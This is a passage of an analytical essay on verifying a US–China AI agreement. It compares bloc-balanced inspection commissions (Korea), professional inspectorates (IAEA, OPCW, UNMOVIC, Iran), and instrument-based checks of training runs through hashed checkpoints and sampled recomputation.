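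Two disputes in the South show that the even split could prevent a joint finding even when access was good. In August 1953 the northern side accused the UN Command of obstructing its Red Cross workers in prisoner-of-war camps. Three mobile teams left the day the Command consented. The Polish and Czechoslovak members upheld the accusation, the Swedes and Swiss rejected it, and the commission submitted two reports. In September a Swedish officer walking around Pusan harbour found 318 crates containing 106 grenade throwers that the Command had not reported. The Swedes and Swiss concluded that the weapons had arrived before the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members disagreed, and again the commission produced no joint report.

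In both disputes each pair of countries sided with the army that had nominated it. The Swedes and Swiss may have been right both times, but bloc balance still pushed Switzerland, a neutral country, into behaving like a member of a bloc. Zala and colleagues write that the Swiss delegation constantly had to take the Swedish position to offset the other pair, and so could not be as independent as it wished.

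Inspectors also had poor access in the non-communist South, where the restrictions were worst by 1956, according to Fritz Real's *Schlussbericht des Chefs der schweizerischen NNSC-Delegation, Minister Real* (2023), the final report he wrote in 1956 as head of the Swiss delegation. The UN Command had handed many of the transit points over to South Korean services and limited the inspectors' movements, mainly to avoid incidents with South Koreans. It also offered helicopter flights over the sites in place of ground inspections, and Real accepted the flights in principle, but only as an exception. Security restrictions had nearly stopped inspections at the southern ports, which he thought could hardly be reconciled with the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members seldom complained, probably because they wanted to preserve the commission no matter what. Real noted that most of the American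 charges against them concerned events before the autumn of 1955.

The even split probably also reduced the inspectors' access. South Korea had never signed the armistice, and its government did not regard the commission as neutral. South Koreans were hostile to Polish and Czechoslovak officers whom they took for enemy agents, and the UN Command restricted all the inspectors to prevent trouble. A team of only Swedes and Swiss might have kept more of its freedom in the South, though hardly in the North.

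The port arrangements would have made the commission ineffective whoever its members were. Grafström thought effective control would take at least a hundred or so inspection sites on each side instead of five. Weilenmann wrote that the Command had accepted Chongjin, Hungnam and Sinanju as ports knowing that inspections there were impossible, and that the northern side had knowingly accepted a southern port without an international airport. If he was right, neither side had insisted on workable inspections.

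### Did the commission restrain the United States?

Iklé's claim that the commission inhibited the American response needs some qualification. The arms limit was a term of the armistice, so it would have bound the United States even without inspections. The United States was also less passive than Iklé suggests. It signed a defence treaty with South Korea in October 1953, kept troops there and, according to Jonsson, brought in weapons and equipment.

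The Command still waited until 1957 to renounce the limit. Its commander had proposed dropping both the commission and the limits on reinforcements in January 1955, and the US Army supported him. The Defense Department thought a unilateral step was undesirable on political and legal grounds. Washington also had to consider the other countries that had fought under the UN flag. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of the Army to the Commander in Chief*, sent early that year, asked the commander for a fully documented case on communist violations that could be made public. A joint finding against the North would have been such a case. The even split therefore contributed to American restraint by denying Washington the official verdict that would have made leaving easier to defend.

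This weakens one defence of balance, which is that a government can act on what its friends on the team report, without waiting for an official finding. After Uiju the United States had Swedish and Swiss testimony as well as its own photographs, and it kept the arms limit for another three years and eight months. The earlier model of mutual restraint assumed that a government resumes the race whenever it discovers cheating. Let q be the probability that it actually does so in time to matter. The condition for restraint becomes

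p × q ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the first set of invented payoffs, the right-hand side was 50 per cent. So if inspectors detect 80 per cent of cheating, the injured side must respond to at least 62.5 per cent of what it discovers, or the other side will gain by cheating.

Defenders of the commission can point out that both sides later wanted to keep it, though neither was asking for the inspections to resume. Northern officers told the Swedish delegation in 1957–58 that the commission was the only obstacle to a new war, and the UN Command privately held much the same view. In 1959 even Syngman Rhee, the South Korean president, praised the work of Sweden and Switzerland. Much of this evidence comes from Swedish officers' reports of praise they received. Both sides also had propaganda motives, since the North used the commission as a platform and the South feared that dissolving it would hand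 the North a victory. The South came to favor the commission only after it had stopped hindering rearmament. Even so, a neutral presence on the border may well have had a calming effect.

### Which of these faults an AI body would share

An AI agreement could let either government demand a visit, as in the nine-seat design, and so avoid the votes that kept mobile teams at Panmunjom. Disputes over findings would be harder to avoid. Nonaligned members could break a tie, but members friendly to the accused government would still publish a dissent, and that government's allies would cite it.

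At Uiju the dispute was over which planes had been there on 27 July, and the inspectors had no agreed inventory to settle it. An AI body would face the same problem if it began work without a count of each country's chips. A Chinese company found with 20,000 undeclared processors could say that it had bought them before the agreement, much as the airfield commander said that his planes had been there before the armistice. The parties would need to exchange inventories and let inspectors check them before the limits took effect.

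The records of a training run are the counterpart of the refused logbooks. A government could call these records military secrets, and in a data centre that does military work this would sometimes be true. Two hours' notice would also do more harm than it did in Korea, because an operator could use the time to pause a forbidden run or move it to another site. Inspectors would then find only legal chips and an incomplete log. Seals or continuous recording would help, provided that the host could not alter the records.

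AI inspectors might find it easier to cover the sites that matter, because large data centres are hard to hide. In Korea, crates could cross the border at far more places than the armistice allowed anyone to watch. But if developers learned to divide training runs among many small sites, AI inspectors would be in Grafström's position, able to visit far fewer places than mattered.

The Korean armistice also gave the injured party no lawful remedy. Both sides had to agree to any amendment, so the Command could escape the arms limit only by violating the armistice, as it accused the North of doing. An AI agreement could allow a proportionate response in advance. If a government withheld the logs of a suspected training run for, say, thirty days, its rival could suspend the matching limit on its own training until the logs were produced, without needing the commission to agree that anyone had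 cheated. Such a clause would answer Iklé's question about what follows detection, though a government that wanted to escape the limit could abuse it by demanding records it knew the other side would never show.

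## The case for professional international staff

Supporters of bloc balance accept that inspectors will favour their own side, as they did in Korea. Supporters of professional international staff want inspectors to set aside their loyalties, work only for the organisation and publish one report instead of two.

### "No neutral men"

The classic dispute over whether such people exist began in the Congo. The United Nations sent troops there in July 1960, soon after independence from Belgium, and its Swedish Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, directed them. When the Congolese government split, the Soviet Union accused him of siding with the colonial powers. On 23 September the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, asked the General Assembly to replace Hammarskjöld's post with a group of three people, one each from the Western military blocs, the socialist states and the neutralist states (*Union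 of Soviet Socialist Republics*, Khrushchev, 1960). The plan became known as the troika.

Khrushchev defended it in a second speech on 3 October, recorded in the United Nations' *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960). He argued that nobody could be "the impartial representative of three different groups of states". The West would have no faith in a Secretary-General from a socialist country, "and that would be understandable", so Moscow could hardly be expected to trust the West's candidate. He added that if the UN ever commanded an army, millions of lives would depend on one man's conscience, and capitalists, communists and neutrals each had their own code of ethics. Some delegates objected that three heads would paralyse the organisation. Khrushchev replied that the West could no longer impose one-sided decisions by force, so any workable decision had to take all three groups into account.

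By April 1961, Khrushchev had told the American columnist Walter Lippmann in an interview that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". Lippmann took this to mean that the Soviet Union would cooperate only if it had a veto over administration as well as policy, according to The Press' *Hopes Fade At Geneva* (1961). Moscow's demand for three test-ban administrators applied the same idea.

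Hammarskjöld (1961) replied in a lecture at Oxford on 30 May, *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*. He granted that officials have convictions. An international civil servant is "not requested to be a neuter", he said, but must watch his own sympathies closely enough to keep them from influencing his actions, as any judge must. Two weeks later he told reporters that "there is no neutral man, but there is, if you have integrity, neutral action".

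Hammarskjöld did not think integrity was enough. Governments often gave him vague instructions because they could agree on nothing more precise, and then disagreed about what he should do. He tried to narrow his discretion by relying on the UN Charter and precedent, and by consulting advisory committees of governments with diverse political positions. He still expected to have to make some controversial decisions himself and to be accused of bias for them.

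Inspectors who count chips have almost no discretion of this kind, so Khrushchev's objection applies most strongly to inspectors who evaluate models. Unlike judges, they would not have a long body of law to draw on.

Hammarskjöld worried most about seconded staff, whom governments lend to an organisation for a year or two and who depend on those governments for their next job. He accepted a reasonable number of them, but thought that a secretariat with more than about a third of its staff on secondment would struggle to serve only the organisation. Washington as well as Moscow put pressure on staff. In 1952 and 1953 American authorities publicly investigated the loyalty of US citizens at the UN, relying largely on inference, and the organisation had to insist that it would not dismiss people merely because a government suspected them.

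A later case supports both men. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who became a UN under-secretary-general in 1973, secretly passed information to the CIA before defecting in 1978. He was not neutral, but he was also the kind of official Hammarskjöld had warned about, a diplomat on loan from a government that controlled his career.

The neutral states had the most to gain from the troika, which would have given them a third of the UN's executive. Few supported it, because they feared the Soviet veto would paralyse the organisation, according to Time, an American magazine with little sympathy for Moscow. After Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in September 1961, the Soviet Union proposed a single acting head with three deputies and no veto, as The Press reported in *Soviet 'Troika' Plan Dropped* (1961). The deputies were to come from the Soviet Union, the United States and Asia or Africa.

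### Inspectors with employers of their own

Two present-day organisations follow Hammarskjöld's model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does similar work under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities and the OPCW has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*

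Both organisations recruit on nearly the same terms. They must put efficiency, competence and integrity first, and then hire from as many regions as possible. Their staff may not seek or accept instructions from any government.

But governments can refuse individual inspectors. The IAEA sends each state the names, nationalities and qualifications of the inspectors it proposes to use there. The state may reject any of them, and may later withdraw its acceptance of someone who has worked there for years. If refusals begin to impede inspections, the IAEA's head can complain to its governing board. The OPCW gives states slightly less room to refuse. A state has 30 days to object to a name on the OPCW's list of proposed inspectors, and once it has received notice of an inspection it cannot remove anyone from that team.

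Iran has used this right for political ends. In January 2007, after the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, it barred 38 IAEA inspectors. In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several more, who according to IAEA head Rafael Grossi made up about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. Inspections continued, but without many of the people who knew the enrichment plants best.

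IAEA safeguards staff do much of their work in Vienna, where they compare what a state declares with what inspectors measure and with other information, such as scientific papers, trade data and tips from other governments. Each open-source analyst follows a set of countries. The staff use these comparisons to reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year (Krawec 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Checking several sources makes cheating harder than it was in Korea, where inspectors at Manpo could only check trains against North Korean paperwork. To go undetected, a false declaration to the IAEA must also agree with satellite images, customs records and dust samples.

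The staff report to governments, which decide how to interpret the facts. The IAEA's board has 35 member states and makes most decisions by simple majority. Its member governments, not the inspectors, formally find a state in "non-compliance", and they can delay that finding by delaying the vote.

Member states have sometimes changed what counts as fact-finding and what counts as judgement. In November 2017 a Russian veto ended the mandate of a joint UN–OPCW team that identified who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The following June the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to give that task to the organisation's own staff, who in 2020 blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks. Russia and Syria rejected the conclusion, but the staff did not need Russia's consent to reach it, as they would have in a commission that gave Russia's friends a veto over findings.

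Governments can also remove an inconvenient chief. In April 2002 the OPCW's members voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss its first head, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani. The United States had led the campaign against him. Bustani said it wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the convention, while American officials accused him of mismanagement. An international labour tribunal ruled the following year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get his job back.

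### Iraq: from borrowed inspectors to UN employees

The UN set up two successive inspectorates for Iraq, one staffed mainly by officials on loan and the other by UN employees. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that it did. Governments seconded most of UNSCOM's inspectors and continued to pay them.

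UNSCOM had the expertise it needed, largely because the governments that sent the inspectors had their own weapons programmes. It supervised the destruction of hundreds of tonnes of chemical agent and collected the evidence that pushed Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had made biological weapons.

Iraq called UNSCOM's inspectors spies, and in November 1997 it expelled the Americans among them. Two months later it blocked a team that it said contained too many Americans and Britons. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let them back. Early in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. So the accusation of spying was at least partly true, and it would probably have destroyed UNSCOM's reputation even if Iraq had been willing to cooperate.

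In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its inspectors signed UN contracts and drew UN pay. Hans Blix, its Swedish head, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return.

Even after these reforms, UNMOVIC waited almost three years to enter Iraq. Inspectors returned only in November 2002, when the Security Council had threatened serious consequences and American troops were gathering in the Gulf. By March 2003 they had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, with few of the standoffs of the 1990s. But Iraq was facing an invasion, so the change of staff probably explains little of its new openness. Saddam Hussein was still accusing the inspectors of spying in January 2003.

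The new staff did give the Security Council a more credible account of what they saw. They found no evidence that Iraq had revived its weapons programmes, but the United States preferred its own intelligence, which was wrong, and invaded. After the war, American investigators found no stockpiles. The most discouraging lesson for AI may be that a professional inspectorate could correctly clear a Chinese data centre and the US government might still believe its own intelligence agencies instead.

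### The IAEA board and Iran

The Iran case is a test of whether governments act on what professional staff report. From 2018, IAEA staff investigated uranium traces at places where Iran had declared no nuclear material. In May 2025 Grossi reported that three of the sites had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran said the evidence was forged. On 12 June the board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain the traces, and it has voted against Iran several times since. The table lists three of these votes.

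| Date | Decision of the board | For | Against | Abstained | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Finds Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Russia, China, Burkina Faso |
| November 2025 | Demands information and access | 19 | 3 | 12 | Russia, China, Niger |
| September 2026 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Russia, China, Niger |

Under the Korean rules, the first of these votes would have ended in deadlock. Russia and China could oppose the finding against their partner but could not block it. They also could not attach a rival technical report, because no Russian or Chinese delegation sat on the inspection teams. The board's membership did not change between November 2025 and September 2026, so the last two rows also show that a net four governments moved from abstaining to voting against Iran. Those governments may have been reacting to Iran's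 refusal to admit inspectors, or to American pressure during a war, as much as to anything the staff reported.

The June finding did not improve access. Iran responded the same day by announcing a new enrichment site. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States later joined the attacks. In early July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The vote and the attacks came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. Iran accused the agency of providing a pretext for the bombing, although Grossi had said publicly that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

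Some access did return. In September 2025 Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on terms for new inspections, and Grossi told the board in November that inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites (IAEA 2025). The board then passed its November resolution (L'Orient Today, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding answers and access from Iran*). Araghchi said that the Western powers had "killed" the Cairo agreement, according to Iran International. Iran used a vote by governments as its reason to withdraw access that the staff had negotiated. A professional inspectorate cannot easily avoid this problem, because the host deals with the board and the inspectors as one organisation.

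Another war began in February 2026. In June, an Iranian envoy said that Iran had let inspectors into sites unaffected by the fighting, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board demands Iran report uranium stocks, grant inspectors access to facilities* (2026). But the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) noted that by September the IAEA had been unable to carry out any inspections in Iran during its latest reporting period.

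The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that, by IAEA estimates, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent before the first attacks. That is a short step from weapons grade, and enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The article adds that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site. The agency does not know how much survives in total. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other site. In November the IAEA reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

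The board reported Iran to the Security Council fifteen months after its finding. It had postponed that step three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). Russia and China can veto any new sanctions in the Council. Iran's mission in Vienna meanwhile accused the agency of "politically influenced reporting", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). At the board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still asking Iran to let inspectors return to the bombed sites, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

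An AI inspectorate would face a harder case because it would inspect great powers. China and the United States each have a veto in the Security Council, while Iran has to rely on the vetoes of its friends. The bombing would also worry both governments, because an accurate inventory of a country's large data centres could serve as a list of targets even if the inspectors who compiled it were honest.

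### Hiring inspectors for AI

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue for a new professional inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, partly on the basis of a database of 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties. Multilateral treaties use inspectors from institutions in 47.4 per cent of cases, against 4.9 per cent for bilateral treaties, where the two parties almost always inspect each other. This is good evidence of what negotiators have chosen, but not of what works. Its relevance also depends on what sort of agreement AI would need. If an agreement mainly covered American and Chinese laboratories, the bilateral figure might be the better guide, even if other states signed too.

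Recruitment would be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000–130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at leading AI developers at perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 200 inspectors $500,000 each would cost only $100 million a year, much less than one large AI data centre. But the UN sets its professional salaries by comparison with the best-paid national civil service, and governments might not like paying inspectors more than the organisation's director. An AI verification body could set its own pay scale outside the UN system. It could also reserve high salaries for the people who assess models, since a competent data-centre technician can count racks and check power meters.

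Keeping staff would also be hard. The OPCW normally limits employment to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame this rule for a loss of expertise. A short limit is even less attractive for AI, because inspectors who expect to return to a company may avoid offending it, and they will take what they have seen with them. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave. An AI inspector who kept such an agreement could still remember that a certain training method had failed at a rival's laboratory, and save a new employer months of work. The inspectorate could pay former staff not to join a developer for a year or two, by which time many of the secrets would be out of date.

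Most people with experience of training frontier models work for American or Chinese companies. A professional inspectorate would therefore either hire many Americans and Chinese or train people from elsewhere. An oath of office would not protect the Americans and Chinese from pressure by their own governments. A Chinese inspector with family in China, or an American who later needs a security clearance, would have reasons to listen to officials from home. Hammarskjöld's answer was a permanent career that did not depend on any government, but few engineers will commit their whole careers to an inspectorate whose treaty might collapse.

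Companies would have some reason to prefer professional staff. Under a balanced commission, an American-aligned inspector at a Chinese site can report directly to Washington. Professional staff are not allowed to do this, and the organisation can dismiss those who do. Krawec suggests that developers might give lists of their hardware to an inspectorate that kept them confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations. She considers this hardly feasible for now, because no organisation has the authority to demand such lists.

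But because of this confidentiality, the injured government learns nothing from the inspection if the chief inspector hesitates or the board blocks the report. Drafters could require the staff to send every inspection report to both powers on the same day, with trade secrets removed. The staff would then have to decide what counts as a trade secret, and each power would suspect that the removed passages contained evidence of a violation.

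Both powers would also refuse inspectors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the inspectorate employs 80 Americans, 50 Chinese and 70 people from other countries, and never sends inspectors to their own country. China refuses all the Americans, plus 30 others from states it regards as American allies. That leaves 40 of the 200 for Chinese sites. The United States refuses all the Chinese and 10 others, which leaves 60 for American sites. Forty people could make regular visits, but they could not watch 20 large sites around the clock, which would take 360 people, with three shifts of six at each site. The two powers would also refuse most of the experts from frontier laboratories.

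The treaty could limit this by letting each state refuse no more than, say, a tenth of the list, or by making it accept a replacement of the same nationality for everyone it rejects. The second rule would stop China from excluding Americans as a group. Beijing would probably resist it for that reason, and Washington would resist the same rule for Chinese inspectors.

### Quotas, deputies and board seats

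Even without formal blocs, rivals find ways to balance an international staff. Hammarskjöld insisted that the Charter's call for wide geographical recruitment had never meant political representation, but governments have since come close to treating the UN's top jobs as a form of it. For years, French officials have run peacekeeping, Americans have run political affairs, and Chinese officials have run economic and social affairs. A Russian has run counter-terrorism since the UN created that post in 2017. These officials have no veto and owe their duty to the UN, but everybody knows which government expects to name each successor. The IAEA's deputy heads have also included an American, a Russian and a Chinese official at the same time.

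The United States and China would probably also divide the senior posts in an AI inspectorate between them. If the head of data-centre inspections were American, China would want the post that oversees model testing. This would do limited harm as long as both officials used the same inspectors and neither could stop a report, but it would do more if each filled a department with people from their own country.

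The board would matter more than the deputies. The IAEA's board could find against Iran because Russia and China had few votes there and most of the undecided members abstained rather than voting against. China would not join a body in which it could expect to lose 19 to 3. If the two camps had equal numbers of seats, the vote would tie whenever the nonaligned members abstained. The professional staff would have established the facts, but there would be no finding unless the treaty let the staff issue one themselves or made their report final when the board failed to overturn it.

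Both powers would then care a great deal about who led the staff. In January 2000, Secretary-General Kofi Annan nominated Rolf Ekéus, the Swede who had led UNSCOM for its first six years, to head the UN's second Iraq inspectorate. Russia, China and France objected, and within weeks the Security Council settled on Blix, who had retired from running the IAEA. But Iraq was not a permanent member and could not hold up the choice. If the United States and China both had to approve the chief inspector of their own laboratories, either could leave the post empty by refusing every candidate. The treaty would need to keep the previous chief in office until they agreed on a successor.

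## The case for instruments in place of inspectors

Governments can refuse, pressure or outvote inspectors, so supporters of technical verification want to leave people as little to judge as possible. Sensors would record what the chips do, and cryptography would show whether anyone had altered the records. The idea has supporters in both China and the United States. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, makes a similar case to American readers.

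Human inspectors would need some of these tools anyway. They can count racks by eye, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a person standing beside a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing.

### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

Twelve American, Chinese and European authors published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) on 24 November 2026. The joint study discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by their names, these seem to rely on people, calculations and equipment respectively.

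Suppose a developer claims that a training run used fewer than 10^25 operations. Under oversight, auditors would read the logs and question the engineers. Under a proof-based approach, the developer would supply evidence that outsiders can check by calculation, for instance by repeating parts of the run. An infrastructure-based approach would use a device on the data centre's chips or their cables to measure the computation as it happens.

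Shih and colleagues call the approaches complementary and add that the mechanisms vary in maturity. They do not go as far as arguing that instruments should replace inspectors altogether.

### Checking one training run

War on the Rocks, an American security magazine, describes a suitable rule under which the United States and China would require developers to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and would prohibit undeclared runs of that size. Suppose a Chinese company declares a run, stating the model's design, the training data, the procedure, the number of chips and the dates.

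Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, each based on a batch of data. The company divides the run into segments and saves a checkpoint at the start of each, with the weights and anything else needed to resume training from there. It then computes a hash of every checkpoint, a short string that would change if even one weight did. It combines the hashes in pairs, then the results in pairs, until a single hash represents thousands of checkpoints. The company sends this hash to the inspectorate. The inspectors cannot reconstruct the model from it, but if they later ask to see a checkpoint, they can tell whether the company has altered it.

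The inspectorate chooses segments at random only after this, because a company that knew the choice beforehand could compute those segments honestly and invent the rest. Neither power should control the random numbers, so each could submit a sealed number, and the inspectorate could combine the two after opening them.

The company hands over the starting checkpoint and the data for each chosen segment. Technicians confirm that these match the hash, rerun the segment on computers that both sides trust, and compare the resulting weights with the ones the company recorded. They have to allow a small tolerance because chips round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results.

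In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this procedure that they designed for scientists checking each other's work. Across 2,700 runs, simulated cheats reversed some of the training signals, trained on wrongly labelled data or made up all or part of a run. The method repeated segments of the submitted run and compared the run statistically with a reference run by the verifier. It rejected at most 4.4 per cent of honest runs. The repeated segments accounted for most of its accuracy, and only they could expose an invented run that copied genuine statistics.

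The statistical comparison would be awkward under an AI agreement, because the inspectors would have to train their own frontier model to get a reference run. Nguyen and colleagues put the total cost of verification at 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of retraining the model, mostly because of this run. The inspectors would probably have to rely on repeated segments alone and set the tolerance some other way.

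### How many segments to repeat

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the inspectors repeat n of them, chosen at random, the chance that they pick at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1 per cent of the segments are false, 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. As a rule of thumb, inspectors need about 3/f checks for that chance, where f is the fraction of segments that are false. They would need about 30 if a tenth were false and 3,000 if a thousandth were. The number of checks hardly depends on the length of the run.

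Checking a training run by repeating parts of it takes a lot of computing time and storage. The example run in the first section used 100,000 chips for 90 days. If the company divides it into 30,000 segments of about four minutes each, repeating 300 of them, or 1 per cent of the computation, would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips another 90 days. Repeating 300 segments a tenth as long would take nine days, but the company would have to save ten times as many checkpoints. One checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters takes up very roughly 14 terabytes, so even 30,000 of them would fill about 420 petabytes.

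Nguyen and colleagues reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 by drawing segments after each pass through the training data and letting the trainer delete the rest. But their formula assumes that the draws stay hidden until the trainer has committed the whole run. An inspectorate that announced the draws during the run would have to avoid revealing how many checks were left.

A cheater also chooses what fraction of the segments to falsify. A company that trained on forbidden data for 13 minutes would falsify only about three of the 30,000 segments, and 300 checks would miss all three about 97 per cent of the time. Sampling is therefore likely to catch a developer that invents or conceals a large part of a run, but not one that needs only a brief violation.

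### What the formula leaves out

The biggest omission by far is undeclared sites. If China trained the forbidden model in an undeclared data centre, every segment of the declared run could be genuine. Then f would be zero, and no number of checks would expose the violation.

In the earlier model of mutual restraint, deterring a government from seeking a very valuable secret lead required a 92 per cent chance of discovery. A government that has decided to cheat will take the route where discovery is least likely. If intelligence agencies would find a hidden site only half the time, the chance of discovery is 50 per cent, even if sampling the declared runs has a 95 per cent chance of exposing a violation there.

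Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think tracking chips from the factory onwards is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, while a developer may be able to spread a training run over many small sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) also focuses on tracking hardware, but it covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards could also be used to violate an agreement. Tracking would still have to start from a verified inventory of existing chips.

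Known chips can also do undeclared work. Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips have done, lets others check the entries, and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The unexplained share of chip time would have to be small. In the 90-day example, 5 per cent would be enough for about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

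*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that each chip in use occasionally record a hash of the weights in its memory, and that inspectors later examine chips at random. Suppose that a forbidden run used 1 per cent of a country's chips and that half of these recorded at least one hash. Each examined chip would have a 0.5 per cent chance of holding evidence, and inspectors would need to examine about 600 for a 95 per cent chance of finding some. This would catch a forbidden run in a declared data centre, but again only if the inspectorate knew about the chips.

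Recomputation can show that a company trained the model it declared on the data it declared, but someone still has to decide whether the data and code are acceptable and whether the finished model is safe. A developer might also forge the training record. Nguyen and colleagues cite studies in which attackers produced false training logs that passed an earlier form of this check, for less than the cost of honest training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting data and code designed to fool recomputation as an unsolved research problem.

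### How mature the methods are

In a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three use equipment: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three use whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In principle, a complete version of any one layer could verify an agreement alone. In July 2025, however, Baker and colleagues expected that states could evade the three equipment-based layers until researchers had made substantial progress.

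That progress had begun by late 2026, mostly on paper and on a small scale. The largest network that Nguyen and colleagues tested had about 500,000 parameters, while the largest open models have around one trillion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates proof of training as "requires R&D".

Researchers have made progress on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes software that reproduces every rounding decision of a graphics chip, so an operator cannot blame a mismatch on numerical noise. The software covers inference, which is the running of a finished model, but not training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) covers both but accepts small numerical differences. Its method reruns sampled blocks inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

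Each of the main ways to avoid trusting the developer has a drawback. Hardware enclaves are fast but require trust in the hardware vendor, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). Rerunning sampled segments of a computation takes little compute but leaves some chance of error. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let anyone confirm a computation without seeing its contents, need neither trusted hardware nor sampling, but they still require a great deal of compute.

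*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) contains a schematic design for a gateway that would record all traffic into and out of a group of chips. Amodo, an engineering firm with an interest in the technology's success, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot with network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo also describes a test site that the start-up Lucid Computing runs on racks of older H100 chips, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, so its results should be better evidence than the builders' own reports.

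| Layer | What it could show | State of development in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which code and model a chip runs | On sale for less sensitive work, but existing chips may not withstand attacks by states |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips matches the declared work | Schematic designs and a pilot on one rack |
| Power sensors with recomputation | Whether declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Experiments on small networks; needs a trusted cluster |
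| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects that staff know about | Little new technology needed, but results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and hidden intentions | Already in use, but third states can hardly check the evidence |

The layers that governments could use soonest depend on people. Scher and Thiergart add that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. An agreement signed in the next year or two would probably rely on human inspectors for most of its checks, so the dispute over their nationality would arise before the devices meant to settle it were ready.

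Money and political interest might speed up the development of verification technology. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July to support tools for pacing AI development, and the think tank IFP wants Washington to accelerate work on verification. But in May, over 100 researchers and engineers at the *AViD Workshop 2026* were still discussing what the technical foundations should be. Governments also may not be waiting for better tools, since Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports no clear consensus on how far a ready-made system would change their decisions.

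### Who builds the devices and holds the keys

*How to Catch a GPU* assesses only technical feasibility and deliberately leaves out questions of sovereignty, but those questions arise as soon as someone has to install the equipment.

The trusted cluster is the clearest case. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) describes a scheme that needs both special verification hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre for confidential computations. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted computing "a tall order". The cluster would receive checkpoints of the most valuable models in both countries, so each government would want to know who designed the cluster's chips, who guards the building and who repairs the machines. A site in a nonaligned state might help, but that state would have to guard secrets that both powers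 would like to steal.

The parties could also use sampling to check the devices. Suppose that American engineers build 200 network taps and Chinese engineers choose 100 at random to take apart. If ten of the 200 contain hidden spying equipment, the chance that the sample misses all ten is about 1 in 1,300. Sampling helps only if the engineers can recognise the equipment. If they found something odd, the two governments might still disagree about whether it was an implant or a manufacturing defect, and someone would have to certify the remaining 100.

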